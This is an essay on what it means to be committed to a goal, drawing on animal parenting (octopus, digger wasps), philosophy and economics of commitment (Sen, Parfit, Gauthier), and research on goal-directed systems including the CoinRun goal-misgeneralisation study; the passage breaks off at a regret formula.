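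If the gland has suppressed a mother octopus's appetite, she may be giving up nothing she wants when she turns down food, so her refusal is weaker evidence that she is putting her eggs before her hunger. Her body deteriorates badly, but she may never be tempted to eat. The runner who would rather be in the bar shows her commitment by running anyway, and we would learn much less from watching someone run who had never liked bars.

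To find out, we would need to see her choose between her eggs and something else she wants. Brooding females of another deep-living species, *Bathypolypus arcticus*, sometimes accepted food by hand in the laboratory, so brooding doesn't always take away appetite. An experimenter could move the food further away and see whether a mother would leave her eggs to get it. Psychologists have used a harsher method on rats, putting an electrified grid between the animal and food, water or a mother's pups, and counting how often the animal crosses. The count measures how much pain it will accept to reach what is on the other side. If a hungry mother crossed more often for her pups than for food, that would be better evidence of attachment than the octopus's fasting. We still wouldn't know whether she could find another way round if the grid were impassable.

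### The goose and the digger wasp

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If somebody takes the egg away after she has started, she may keep drawing her bill towards the nest as though it were still there. At that moment, she isn't adjusting her movement to whether an egg is getting closer to the nest.

People make similar mistakes. Someone who expects one more stair will put her foot down hard on the landing, and we don't conclude that she had no interest in getting upstairs. If the goose then looks for the egg, her fixed movement is part of a pursuit that she can still correct. If she settles down as soon as she finishes the movement, wherever the egg is, it is harder to say that getting it back was her goal.

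The most famous example of animal rigidity is the *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stores paralysed crickets in a burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, and she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. They repeat this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story popular, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is merely mechanical.

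In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations and found that the wasps' behavior varied. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also saw wasps in another colony of the same species stop repeating the routine. After two or three attempts, one of them seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Fabre treated such wasps as exceptions. In America, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of a related species on three days. She broke the routine after four repetitions on each of the first two days and after seven on the third.

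Keijzer gives most weight to Jane Brockmann's five-year study, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps by moving the prey, in random order, to 15 positions between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times. Ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in without another inspection, five gave up searching for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

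Going back in can also be useful. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow to grab their prey head first, and parasites may get in while the wasp is away. Brockmann thought that the repetition keeps the prey from getting stuck, which easily happens if the wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position.

The wasp in Wooldridge's story is persistent. She fetches the cricket forty times and never gives up on it, but she has no second way of getting it into the burrow. The researcher Walter Teschner watched a wasp that did find one. She was nesting on a steep sandy slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she carried it to a point above the entrance, held it back with her legs as she turned, and pulled it in.

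The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife found more flexible behavior in a wasp species that tends several nests at once. Before bringing more food to a nest, the wasp visits it without a caterpillar. The couple changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and found that she adjusted how much she brought according to the larva's size and how many caterpillars it had left. The visit could affect what she did for the rest of that day and even the next. Yet when they displaced a caterpillar at the entrance, wasps of the same species repeated the inspection up to twenty times. The same wasp can follow a rigid routine at the entrance and still match the food she brings to the needs of her young.

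### Is it commitment or only instinct?

One argument for calling these mothers committed is that the last few sections removed most of the reasons not to. Peter didn't choose his attachment, and the second Tom doesn't know about his. The octopus stayed with her eggs for 53 months, and the digger wasps kept returning to their prey when experimenters interfered. If a human parent did as much, we would call her committed without first asking whether she understood her own motives.

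A sceptic can answer that these animals seem to lack something human parents have. On Frankfurt's view, Peter wants to go on caring about Nell, but nothing suggests that an octopus wants to go on wanting to brood. She fits Alonso's and Bratman's accounts no better. The sceptic can say instead that she has a strong drive, a state that pushes an animal towards certain behaviour, as thirst makes it seek water. If the drive explains everything she does, calling her committed adds nothing.

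This is a good reason for caution, but calling something a drive or an instinct doesn't settle whether the agent is committed. An instinct is behaviour an animal doesn't have to learn, and Peter may have been acting on one when he first picked Nell up. It matters whether his attachment now depends entirely on that impulse. Even when he feels only tired, he remembers what happened the last time he was late, and he has arranged his life around being there. His attachment has several supports and can survive if one of them fails, while the octopus's care seems to depend heavily on a single gland.

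The octopus may therefore be a weaker example of commitment than her 53 months of brooding suggest. There is plenty of evidence that she persists, but very little that she resists anything or would try something else if her usual way of brooding stopped working. The wasps are much less steadfast, and some of Brockmann's abandoned their prey. But a wasp that finds a new way to get a caterpillar into her burrow, or brings more food because her larva needs it, does something we would expect of a committed agent. If we call any of these mothers committed, it is odd to start with the octopus just because she suffers most.

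None of this depends on whether the animals are conscious. A wasp could adjust her deliveries to the state of her larva with or without experiencing anything, and the observations would be the same. Someone might argue that commitment requires an agent to whom the outcome matters, and that nothing matters to an agent without experience. This is a serious position about what gives a commitment its value or importance, but it doesn't help explain why one agent keeps to a goal and another drops it.

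### The young, a stimulus or the genes

It is also unclear what an animal mother is committed *to*. The octopus's behaviour protected her young, kept her in contact with a clutch of eggs, and helped to pass on her genes. In ordinary life these happen together, so we can't learn which of them, if any, is her goal by watching her care for her eggs. Fleig-Goldstein's test can't settle this either, because the experimenter picks a goal and then measures how well the animal keeps to it, and the octopus would do well on all three.

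The spread of genes is the easiest to set aside. Robison and colleagues explain the long brooding partly by the survival advantage of large, well-developed hatchlings. That helps explain why there are octopuses that brood for so long, but it doesn't follow that any octopus is *trying* to spread her genes. We can see the difference in human parents. Ines shares no more genes with her adopted daughter, who has the same illness as Nell, than with a stranger's child, but she gets up in the night just as Peter does. If Peter learned that the hospital had given him the wrong baby, he would still go to Nell when her alarm sounded.

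It is harder to tell whether the octopus is committed to her young or to a stimulus, such as the feel or smell of eggs. If someone replaced her eggs with good replicas and she went on brooding, she might care only about the stimulus, or she might have mistaken the replicas for her eggs. Peter would be making that kind of mistake if he sat all night beside a bed in which somebody had hidden a dummy, because he would be trying to protect Nell. But before we can call the octopus mistaken, we need some reason to think that she was after more than the feel of eggs.

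One reason to say that the octopus wanted her eggs would be that she responded to signs of the deception. Peter would pull back the blanket if the breathing sounded wrong, and once he found the dummy he would look for his daughter. Similarly, if the octopus inspected the replicas, rejected them when they failed to grow and searched for her eggs, it would be more natural to say that she wanted the eggs. If she stayed with anything of the right shape and texture, no matter how many other signs showed that her eggs were elsewhere, the stimulus would be the better candidate for what she wanted.

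The wasps that visited the plaster nests partly pass such a test. They responded to how much the larva had grown as well as to how much food it had left, so they weren't simply filling a hole with caterpillars. But a wasp might be reacting to a few cues that usually go with a healthy larva, and stop once those cues were right even if the larva was unhealthy. To find out, we would have to vary the cues separately from the larva's health. Nobody tested whether the octopus in the canyon was responding to her eggs or only to the feel of them. She would have looked the same for 53 months whether she was protecting her young or only keeping something egg-shaped under her arms.

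## Can an agent be committed to a goal that is bad for it?

Peter has a weak heart and very little money because he gave up his career to sit up with Nell. Most people would say he is committed to a goal that is bad for him. But economists have often used "preference" in a way that makes it impossible to choose what is worse for oneself, and a popular philosophical theory of welfare seems to imply that Peter has sacrificed nothing.

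"Bad for him" can mean several things. Peter's broken nights are bad for his welfare, which is how well his own life goes, but they don't go against his preferences if he would rather stay than leave. They might also be bad for the goal itself, because Nell would be safer with his sister if Peter is tired enough to sleep through the alarm. A biologist might mean his reproductive fitness, roughly the number of descendants he can expect to leave, which is lower if looking after Nell keeps him from having more children.

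### Sen on sympathy and commitment

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest, though he didn't believe this was true of most people. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen asks why economists have built so much on this assumption. He describes two motives for helping other people, only one of which fits the assumption.

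Sen uses *sympathy* to mean that one's own welfare depends on somebody else's. If hearing about torture makes you sick, and you try to stop it so that you will feel better, you are acting from sympathy, which Sen considers egoistic. If hearing about it doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from *commitment*.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first says, and the second points out that this is the one he has got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's enjoyment would have pleased him more than the larger apple, he has lost nothing. His annoyance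 suggests that taking it would have been a sacrifice.

Sen first defines a committed choice as one that the agent believes will leave her worse off than an alternative would. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains that Sen then widens the definition to include choices that happen to be best for the agent, provided that this isn't why she makes them. The test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected it to be worse for her. On a quiet night, Peter may enjoy reading beside Nell's bed more than anything else, but he is still acting from commitment because he would be there even if he hated it.

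Sen describes a motive, and a motive may last only a minute. Someone who gives up a seat on a train can pass Sen's test and never think of the other passenger again. A miser who holds on to his gold through illness and loneliness fails the test if all he ever wanted was to be better off. Sen shows that people can aim at something other than their own welfare, but being committed to a goal, in the sense of staying attached to it, takes more than that.

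### Is the commitment just another preference?

An economist might answer that if the boy would have taken the small apple, he must have preferred it. In revealed preference theory, choosing one thing when you could have had another shows that you prefer the first, and your "utility" is a number that represents these preferences. As long as your choices are consistent, you will appear to be maximising your own utility, whether you are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

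Sen uses the term "definitional egoism" for describing every consistent person as maximising something called utility, which doesn't show that what they choose is good for them. He thinks a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the chooser's welfare is only one of them. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* repeats his example of someone choosing from a basket of fruit. She likes mangoes better than apples, but leaves the last mango if someone else has yet to choose, because she doesn't want to seem greedy. If she were the last to choose, she would take it. An observer who ignored her manners would have to conclude that her preferences between mangoes and apples are contradictory.

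Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, also rejects revealed preference theory, but he thinks Sen is wrong to want several notions of preference. He recommends keeping a single notion and studying the many factors that determine what people prefer. We could then say that Peter prefers to stay, all things considered, and that his own welfare is one of the things he considered. This seems clearer, and it still allows Peter to prefer what is worse for him.

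Sen also makes the more radical claim that people can have good reason not to pursue their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. The philosopher Philip Pettit objected in 2005. According to Cudd, he distinguishes commitments that change a person's goals from commitments that displace them. Peter's commitment changed his goals, since Nell's safety is now one of them. Pettit doubts that anyone can intentionally act on a commitment that displaces her goals, because acting intentionally seems to involve pursuing a goal of one's own. Peter and Schmid (2005), in the introduction to their *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, give the objection as the claim that agents "cannot pursue other people's goals without making them their own".

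Sen replies with an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sun in a window seat on an aeroplane when your neighbour asks you to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. You think the game is silly and that he would be better off reading a newspaper, but you lower the shade. Sen argues that you are following a rule of good behaviour that limits how you pursue your own goals, and that you have not adopted your neighbour's goal.

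You only want to avoid getting in your neighbour's way. If your goal were for people to enjoy their games, you might walk down the aisle offering to lower other shades, and you have no inclination to do that. A critic can say that you must still have the goal of being considerate, but Sen is right that acting this way differs from how people usually pursue goals.

Cudd describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If the motive for a committed action comes from outside the agent, the action doesn't express her agency, but if it comes from inside, the motive seems to be one of her goals after all. She answers that people have "tacit" commitments, which regulate what they do without their being aware of them. This may describe a passenger who lowers the window shade when asked, out of habitual politeness, but it is less clear how it explains a passenger who thinks the request over and decides to be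 accommodating.

Peter can still be committed to a goal that is bad for him. He needs only to think, in Sen's words, "no matter what happens to me, I must help her", and he can think this while her safety is his own goal. Sen also argues that such a person need not be irrational, because he considers a choice rational if the reasons for it would survive the agent's own careful scrutiny. Reasons for a great sacrifice can survive that scrutiny, as can reasons for looking after oneself.

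### Overvold on self-sacrifice

According to desire theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In 1980, Mark Overvold argued that a simple version of this theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* presents his argument as a test of whether the theory gives the right answer in clear cases of benefit and harm.

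Overvold thinks that a person sacrifices herself only if she acts voluntarily, expects to lose by it, and had an alternative that would have been better for her. Suppose Peter knows all the relevant facts and freely chooses to stay with Nell. Then staying is presumably what he most wants, all things considered. If his welfare consists in getting what he most wants when fully informed, no alternative would have been better for him. He could still harm himself by mistake, but he couldn't knowingly sacrifice himself. The more Frankfurt's wholehearted lover wants his child to be safe, the less he can lose by dying for her, which makes his case the strangest.

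Overvold's solution was to count only desires that can't be satisfied unless the agent is alive at the time. The dying mother who puts money in trust for her daughter's education then gains nothing when her daughter graduates, so her gift can be a sacrifice. But Peter also wants to look after Nell himself, which he can do only while he is alive. If this is his strongest desire, the revised theory still implies that his broken nights are good for him.

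In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), Richard Brandt finds the restriction counterintuitive and rejects the whole desire theory. One of his reasons is that we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Another is that people's desires change. At twenty-five Peter may have wanted above all to play in an orchestra, and at forty he wants above all to keep Nell safe. Anyone who holds a desire theory has to say which desire determines how well his life has gone.

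A defender of the theory could count all the desires a person has over a lifetime. Peter gets what he wants most, but he also wants to play music, sleep through the night and have lunch with his friends. If these desires together outweigh his desire to look after Nell, he has made himself worse off by always acting on the strongest one. The theory could then count many such choices as sacrifices, but not the choice of a father whose desire to protect his daughter outweighs all his others combined.

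Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, proposes another way to separate welfare from what people try to get. Wanting something can mean merely being disposed to pursue it, or it can mean being genuinely attracted to it, and he thinks only genuine attraction affects welfare. If Peter resents every night but can't bring himself to leave, he wants to stay only in the first sense, so on this view staying does him no good. But a father who adores his daughter can be genuinely attracted to keeping her safe and still ruin his life by doing so.

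Rejecting a theory of welfare is better than concluding that nobody has ever made a sacrifice. Desire theorists mostly seem to agree, since they keep revising the theory to allow for sacrifice. A desire theorist who insists that Peter has lost nothing will have to describe the change in his health over the past six years as something other than a loss.

### When selection favours a fatal act

A mother's death can be very bad for her and still increase her expected number of surviving offspring. Suppose a snake reaches a nest of eight chicks. If the mother fights, she will drive it off but die of her wounds, and her mate will raise six of the chicks. If she flees, only one chick will survive, but she can expect to raise three more in later years.

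| | Chicks that survive now | Chicks she can expect to raise later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fights and dies | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| She flees | 1 | 3 | 4 |

She saves five chicks by fighting and forgoes three. Each chick has an even chance of inheriting any particular copy of a gene she carries, so fighting passes on three copies on average and fleeing passes on two. A gene that makes mothers more likely to fight in situations like this will tend to spread, even though fighting kills them.

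In general, selection favours fatal defence when the extra young saved now, *S*, outnumber the future young forgone, *F*. If fighting kills the mother with probability *d*, the condition is *S* > *dF*. A younger bird that could expect to raise seven more chicks would do better to flee, leaving eight surviving young instead of the six she would leave by fighting. For an octopus that breeds only once or a spider whose young eat her, *F* is close to zero, so saving a few young may be enough. The calculation assumes that each surviving chick is equally likely to breed and that the population isn't growing. In a growing population, young born earlier contribute more to later generations.

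The biologist W. D. Hamilton extended this reasoning to other relatives in 1964. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely they are related. If the chicks belonged to the bird's full sister, *r* would be one half. Selection would not favour losing three of her own chicks to save five of her sister's, because half of five is less than three.

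Like the octopus, the mother bird doesn't have to be trying to spread her genes. Even if selection favoured mothers who behaved as she does, she gains nothing from that. A commitment doesn't have to be good for fitness either. If Peter has no more children because of Nell, and Nell never has any, his devotion will have been bad for his fitness as well as his health, but he is no less devoted to her.

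### Wasps that fight for what they have spent

Selection can also favour a rule that gives the wrong answer in many cases. Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann studied one such rule in *Do digger wasps commit the Concorde fallacy?* (1980). The fallacy is to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, as the British and French governments supposedly did with the Concorde airliner.

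A female great golden digger wasp stocks her burrow with paralysed katydids, a kind of bush-cricket. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow for a while without meeting. When they meet, they fight, and the loser leaves her katydids behind. The winner can use all of them, whoever caught them, so a burrow with five katydids is worth the same to both wasps even if one brought four and the other brought one.

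Dawkins and Brockmann found, however, that how long a wasp was prepared to fight depended on how many katydids she had brought herself, not on how many were in the burrow. They suggested that the wasps may be unable to assess the total. If so, a wasp's own contribution is a rough guide to the burrow's value, and a rule based on it may do well enough on average. The bold agents in the Tileworld likewise did well by seldom reconsidering, although they must have missed some good opportunities.

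This persistence is hard to interpret as commitment to providing for a future larva. If a wasp could tell that the burrow was full and still gave it up easily because she had brought little of the food, she would be failing at that goal. Ruth would be making a similar mistake if she stayed in a poor Portuguese class because she had already paid for it, when she could move to a better one for free. She might look committed to the class, but she would be less likely to learn Portuguese.

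### Dispositions that pay even when some acts don't

An agent may benefit from a tendency to act against its own interests if others know about it. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines that Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he can take the briefcase safely. If Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to sue anyway, he will probably leave it alone, and Jones will keep both his briefcase and his earnings.

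Frank thinks emotions such as anger, guilt and love help people in this way, because they make it hard to do whatever is most profitable at the moment. Someone who loves you is less likely to leave when a better prospect appears, so it is safer to build a life with her than with someone who keeps comparing offers. But this works only if other people can recognise the emotion and it is hard to fake. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found some support for this in an experiment. Strangers talked for half an hour, then played a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Their predictions of who would cheat were better than chance, though far from perfect.

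In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational people would choose the disposition of a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she would gain by cheating. A *straightforward maximiser*, by contrast, always does what is best for herself at the time.

Suppose two people get 2 points each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers and the other half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, he exploits her 20% of the time. All other meetings end with 1 point each. On Gauthier's model, the constrained maximisers average 1.3 points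 and the straightforward ones 1.2. If the straightforward maximisers exploit constrained ones 30% of the time instead, they do better, averaging 1.3 against 1.25. Whether trustworthy people do better therefore depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions.

Even when a disposition would benefit people, they can't always acquire it by deciding to. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Gregory Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention, you will be paid before it is time to drink, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. You aren't allowed to arrange a penalty for changing your mind.

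You have an excellent reason to form the intention to drink the toxin, but you know that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Kavka concludes that you probably can't form the intention, because intending to do something depends on having reasons to do it, and you win the prize only for intending. This may be why Frank relies on emotions. Jones doesn't have to persuade himself that a day in court is worth $300, because he is already furious.

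In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a disposition that is good for someone even though it regularly makes her do things that are bad for her. His example is Kate, a novelist who cares so much about writing good books that she works until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less. But she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find her work boring, which would be even worse for her.

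### Does a good disposition justify what it makes someone do?

Gauthier originally thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagrees, and gives an example in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Taking the drug was rational because it made threats useless against him, but what he says and does under its influence is still irrational.

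In later work, including *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up the general principle. He proposed that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. By this test you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But the test does not support carrying out a threat that has failed. If Smith steals the briefcase anyway, suing would leave Jones $100 worse off than if he had never been disposed to sue, so he should not sue.

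This is an improvement, but it is still hard to see why you should drink the toxin. By tomorrow afternoon, the money is yours whether or not you make yourself ill. Being better off than if you had never formed the intention explains why you are glad you formed it, but doesn't mean you gain anything by drinking.

A good disposition can more plausibly justify failing to check whether a choice is right than making a choice the agent knows is bad. Sen describes a woman who orders decaffeinated coffee after dinner out of habit, because ordinary coffee keeps her awake. Her choice is rational even if she doesn't think about it, since she would have good reasons for it if she did. On a night when she has to stay awake to drive home, those reasons no longer hold. We could excuse her for ordering decaf without thinking, as Bratman excuses people who don't reconsider a plan because of a generally useful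 habit. But if she remembers the drive and orders decaf anyway, she can't defend her choice by saying that the habit usually helps her sleep.

Peter has good reason to make a habit of going to Nell as soon as he hears the alarm, without stopping to think. One night his chest hurts, and his sister, who is staying with them, is already in Nell's room. If he gets up out of habit before he remembers this, he isn't being unreasonable. If he knows that Nell is in good hands and that the stairs might kill him, the habit's usefulness on other nights gives him no reason to climb them. He may climb them anyway, and that wouldn't make him any less committed. But we might wonder whether his goal is still only for Nell to be safe, or also for him to be the one who keeps her safe.

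## How can a commitment be recognised when the environment changes?

Peter might want Nell to be safe, or he might want to be the one who keeps her safe. On most nights he would climb the stairs either way. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when something changes, as it did on the night his sister got there first.

Some philosophers and scientists have tried to define goal-directed behaviour entirely by how an agent responds to changes in its environment, without reference to what it thinks or feels. Such a definition would be useful for octopuses and robots, because nobody can ask them what their goals are. It would still have to distinguish a parent caring for a child from a thermostat keeping a room at a set temperature.

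### Persistence and plasticity

Suppose Peter loses sight of Nell at a street market. He heads back to the stall where she was standing, a crowd sweeps him into a side street, and he heads for the stall again. This is *persistence*, which means resuming pursuit of a goal after a disturbance. When he finds the road closed, he cuts through a car park. When she isn't at the stall, he rings her phone and then tries the bus stop. This is *plasticity*, which means reaching the same goal by different routes or from different starting points. An agent can have one without much of the other, like the digger wasp in Wooldridge's story, which was persistent but hardly plastic.

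Biologists and philosophers took up these ideas in the middle of the twentieth century because they wanted to describe purposeful behaviour without appealing to a vital force or treating animals as if they were people. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a match between an agent's behaviour and changes in its surroundings, as when a hawk turns whenever its prey turns. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity. He considered behaviour more plastic the wider the range of circumstances in which it would lead to the same end. Beni and Friston (2024) report in *Carving teleology at its joints* that the philosopher Ernest Nagel required both plasticity and persistence, and accepted that people, living things without intentions and machines could all show them.

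The biologist Daniel McShea has argued that something larger than the agent usually guides it. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food follows a chemical gradient. The gradient extends well beyond the bacterium, so the bacterium can still follow it after being knocked to one side.

A ball in a bowl seems to pass both tests. It rolls back after a push, and it reaches the bottom from any side. Nagel saw that his criteria might include every process that restores an equilibrium, so he also required that whatever corrects a disturbance be able to vary independently of it. The ball fails this condition, because its position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back. A thermostat meets it, because its heater can be on or off at any temperature. Beni and Friston note that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the thermostat in 1948 as an example of negative feedback,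 in which a system measures how far it is from a desired state and acts to reduce the difference.

### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an "optimising system" more exactly, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, which he calls its basin of attraction. The system must also keep this tendency when something disturbs it along the way.

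One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess *x* to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If somebody changes the guess while the program is running, it can still reach the right answer, whereas most software would crash or give the wrong one. The program doesn't recover from every change, though Flint treats any number as a possible starting point. If somebody changes the guess to −1, it settles on *minus* the square root of two. Several successful tests can easily miss the edge of a basin, the set of starting points that lead to the same answer.

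Flint also describes builders who arrive one morning to find that someone has taken down some of their walls. They put the walls back, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. By contrast, moving one billiard ball changes where all the balls come to rest. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but won't bring back any that gets out.

*Defining optimization* raises the objection that, whatever a system ends up doing, someone can claim afterwards that this exact outcome was its target. Billiard balls, for example, always come to rest somewhere, and someone could call that arrangement their target. An observer can rule out such claims by naming the target first, then disturbing the system and seeing whether it still gets there.

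Flint applies his definition to the agent and its surroundings as a single system. He thinks it often makes no sense to ask which part is doing the optimising. A person can't earn money without a liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is trying to earn money. Nor can we divide a growing tree into a part that acts and a part that is acted on. Robots are different because we can tell a robot apart from the vase it is moving. Flint calls this separation *duality*.

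To recognise a commitment, we have to distinguish the agent's contribution from its environment's. Suppose Nell gets separated from her father, Peter, in a market where wardens find every lost child within ten minutes and return her to her parents. From almost any starting point, Nell ends up back with Peter, and she would do so just as reliably if he had stopped for a beer. Her return therefore doesn't show whether she can depend on him. To judge that, we need to know what he contributes to it.

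### A ball, a thermostat and a parent

If the market has no wardens, Flint's definition fits Peter's search. It also fits a ball in a bowl and a thermostat with its heater.

| | Target states | Starting states | What it recovers from | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the bottom | Ball anywhere inside the bowl | A push | A ridge across the slope |
| Thermostat | Room at about 20 degrees | Any colder room that the heater can warm | An open window | A hot lamp beside the sensor |
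| Parent | Child found and safe | Child lost anywhere he can search | A closed road, bad directions, a flat phone battery | A false report that she is safe, if he believes it |

Flint regards such differences as a matter of degree. A robot with the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling. The valley with the robot can therefore overcome more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone. On this view, Peter's search is a more robust version of what the ball does.

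Peter tolerates more disturbances than the ball or the thermostat, and he can also move away from his goal in order to reach it. If Nell is on the other side of a fence, he will walk two hundred metres in the wrong direction to find a gate. The ball can't climb a ridge to reach lower ground, and the thermostat can't let the room cool for an hour while it orders a better heater. In 1890 the psychologist William James drew a similar contrast between Romeo, who finds a way round the wall that separates him from Juliet, and iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet.

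To explain this difference, Beni and Friston distinguish systems that only respond to what is happening now from systems that can model the future outcomes of actions they haven't taken. An agent of the second kind can have a goal in the sense of an intended future state, which may never come about. They write that you and I can have goals like that, "but the weather cannot". They call this feature temporal depth and describe it using the free energy principle, a mathematical framework on which organisms act and update their internal models to reduce surprise.

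Temporal depth may explain how Peter gets round the fence, but not why he makes the effort. Another father could see the gate just as clearly and decide to wait in the café until someone brought his daughter back. The thermostat is more persistent than either father, since it will keep responding to open windows for twenty years. Planning gives an agent more ways to keep to a goal, but how firmly the agent is attached to that goal is a separate question.

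### Why success in one environment does not identify the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by knowing its best course of action in several environments. Even perfect knowledge of what Peter does when he is alone with Nell could leave us unsure whether he wants her to be safe or wants to rescue her himself.

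In a 2022 experiment that made this problem well known in AI research, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents tended to run past it to the end.

In training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always required the same moves. The agents persisted and coped with new arrangements of obstacles, so anyone who had watched only the training would have said they were after the coin. The new levels show that the agents weren't pursuing the coin, but not what they were pursuing instead. They might have been trying to reach the end of the level, or just to keep moving right. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need levels that end on the left.

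The useful changes are therefore the ones after which an agent would act differently depending on which of the rival goals it had. Moving the coin once revealed more about the agents' goal than a thousand new arrangements of obstacles would have. Ruth's offer of double pay tested counterfactual robustness. Moving the coin did not, because it gave the agents no reason to want something else and changed only which actions would get them the coin.

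### When the surroundings do some of the work

When the environment makes success easy, success is also weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill examine how much people and programs rely on this kind of help from the environment. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the normal activities there. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, because the space under a chair matters to them in different ways.

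People keep lifeworlds in order, and this saves them thinking. Shoppers don't have to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, because shops put it in the dairy section, which can be seen from a distance. A cook needn't remember whether she has broken the eggs if she can see them in the bowl. Kettles whistle, and gas companies add a smell to natural gas, so people don't have to keep checking for danger. Agre and Horswill build on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations function with people of limited rationality because they give each person a structured setting in which fairly simple decisions are good enough.

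A mother who meets her son at the school gate at three o'clock every day may show very little about her commitment to collecting him, because the school brings him to the same place at the same time and she only has to turn up. If the school closed early one day and sent the children to a church hall, we would learn much more from whether and how she tried to find him.

Keeping a home orderly can also be part of someone's commitment. Agre and Horswill point out that if a hospital temporarily had no patients, its staff would still wash their hands and disinfect the bathrooms. Because they can't see germs, they follow routines that keep the building clean whether or not it needs cleaning at that moment. An observer who asked how each wash helped a patient that day would find no answer. Peter similarly keeps Nell's medicine in the same drawer and clears toys from her floor in the afternoon,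 which is partly why his response at night looks effortless.

An unfamiliar environment takes these supports away. If Peter and Nell stay in a hotel and he can't find her medicine in the dark, that is no evidence that he is less devoted to her there. Agre and Horswill find something similar in their program Toast. Versions of it with very different control structures share a common structure and differ in how they record the state of the task in the positions or conditions of objects. Moving those objects could destroy such a program's record of what it had already done without changing its goal.

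### Lacking the commitment or lacking the ability

When an agent stops succeeding after a change, it may no longer be pursuing the goal, or it may not know how to reach it. The CoinRun agents still ran and jumped competently, so they could have reached many of the coins they passed. By contrast, a father who loses his daughter in a foreign city may search for her all afternoon but walk in circles because he can't read the street signs.

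We could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If we give the father a translator and he goes straight to the nearest police station, he had lacked only the ability. We could also keep his ability the same and change the goal. If he tracks down his lost suitcase across the city by evening but gives up on his daughter after ten minutes, his trouble with the street signs doesn't explain why he gave up.

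*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that pursuing a goal successfully as the environment changes can require a causal model, which records what affects what and so what would happen if someone intervened. A person who knows only that umbrellas and wet streets go together can predict one from the other, but needs a causal model to know that handing out umbrellas won't make the streets wet.

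They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*:

```
regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy
```

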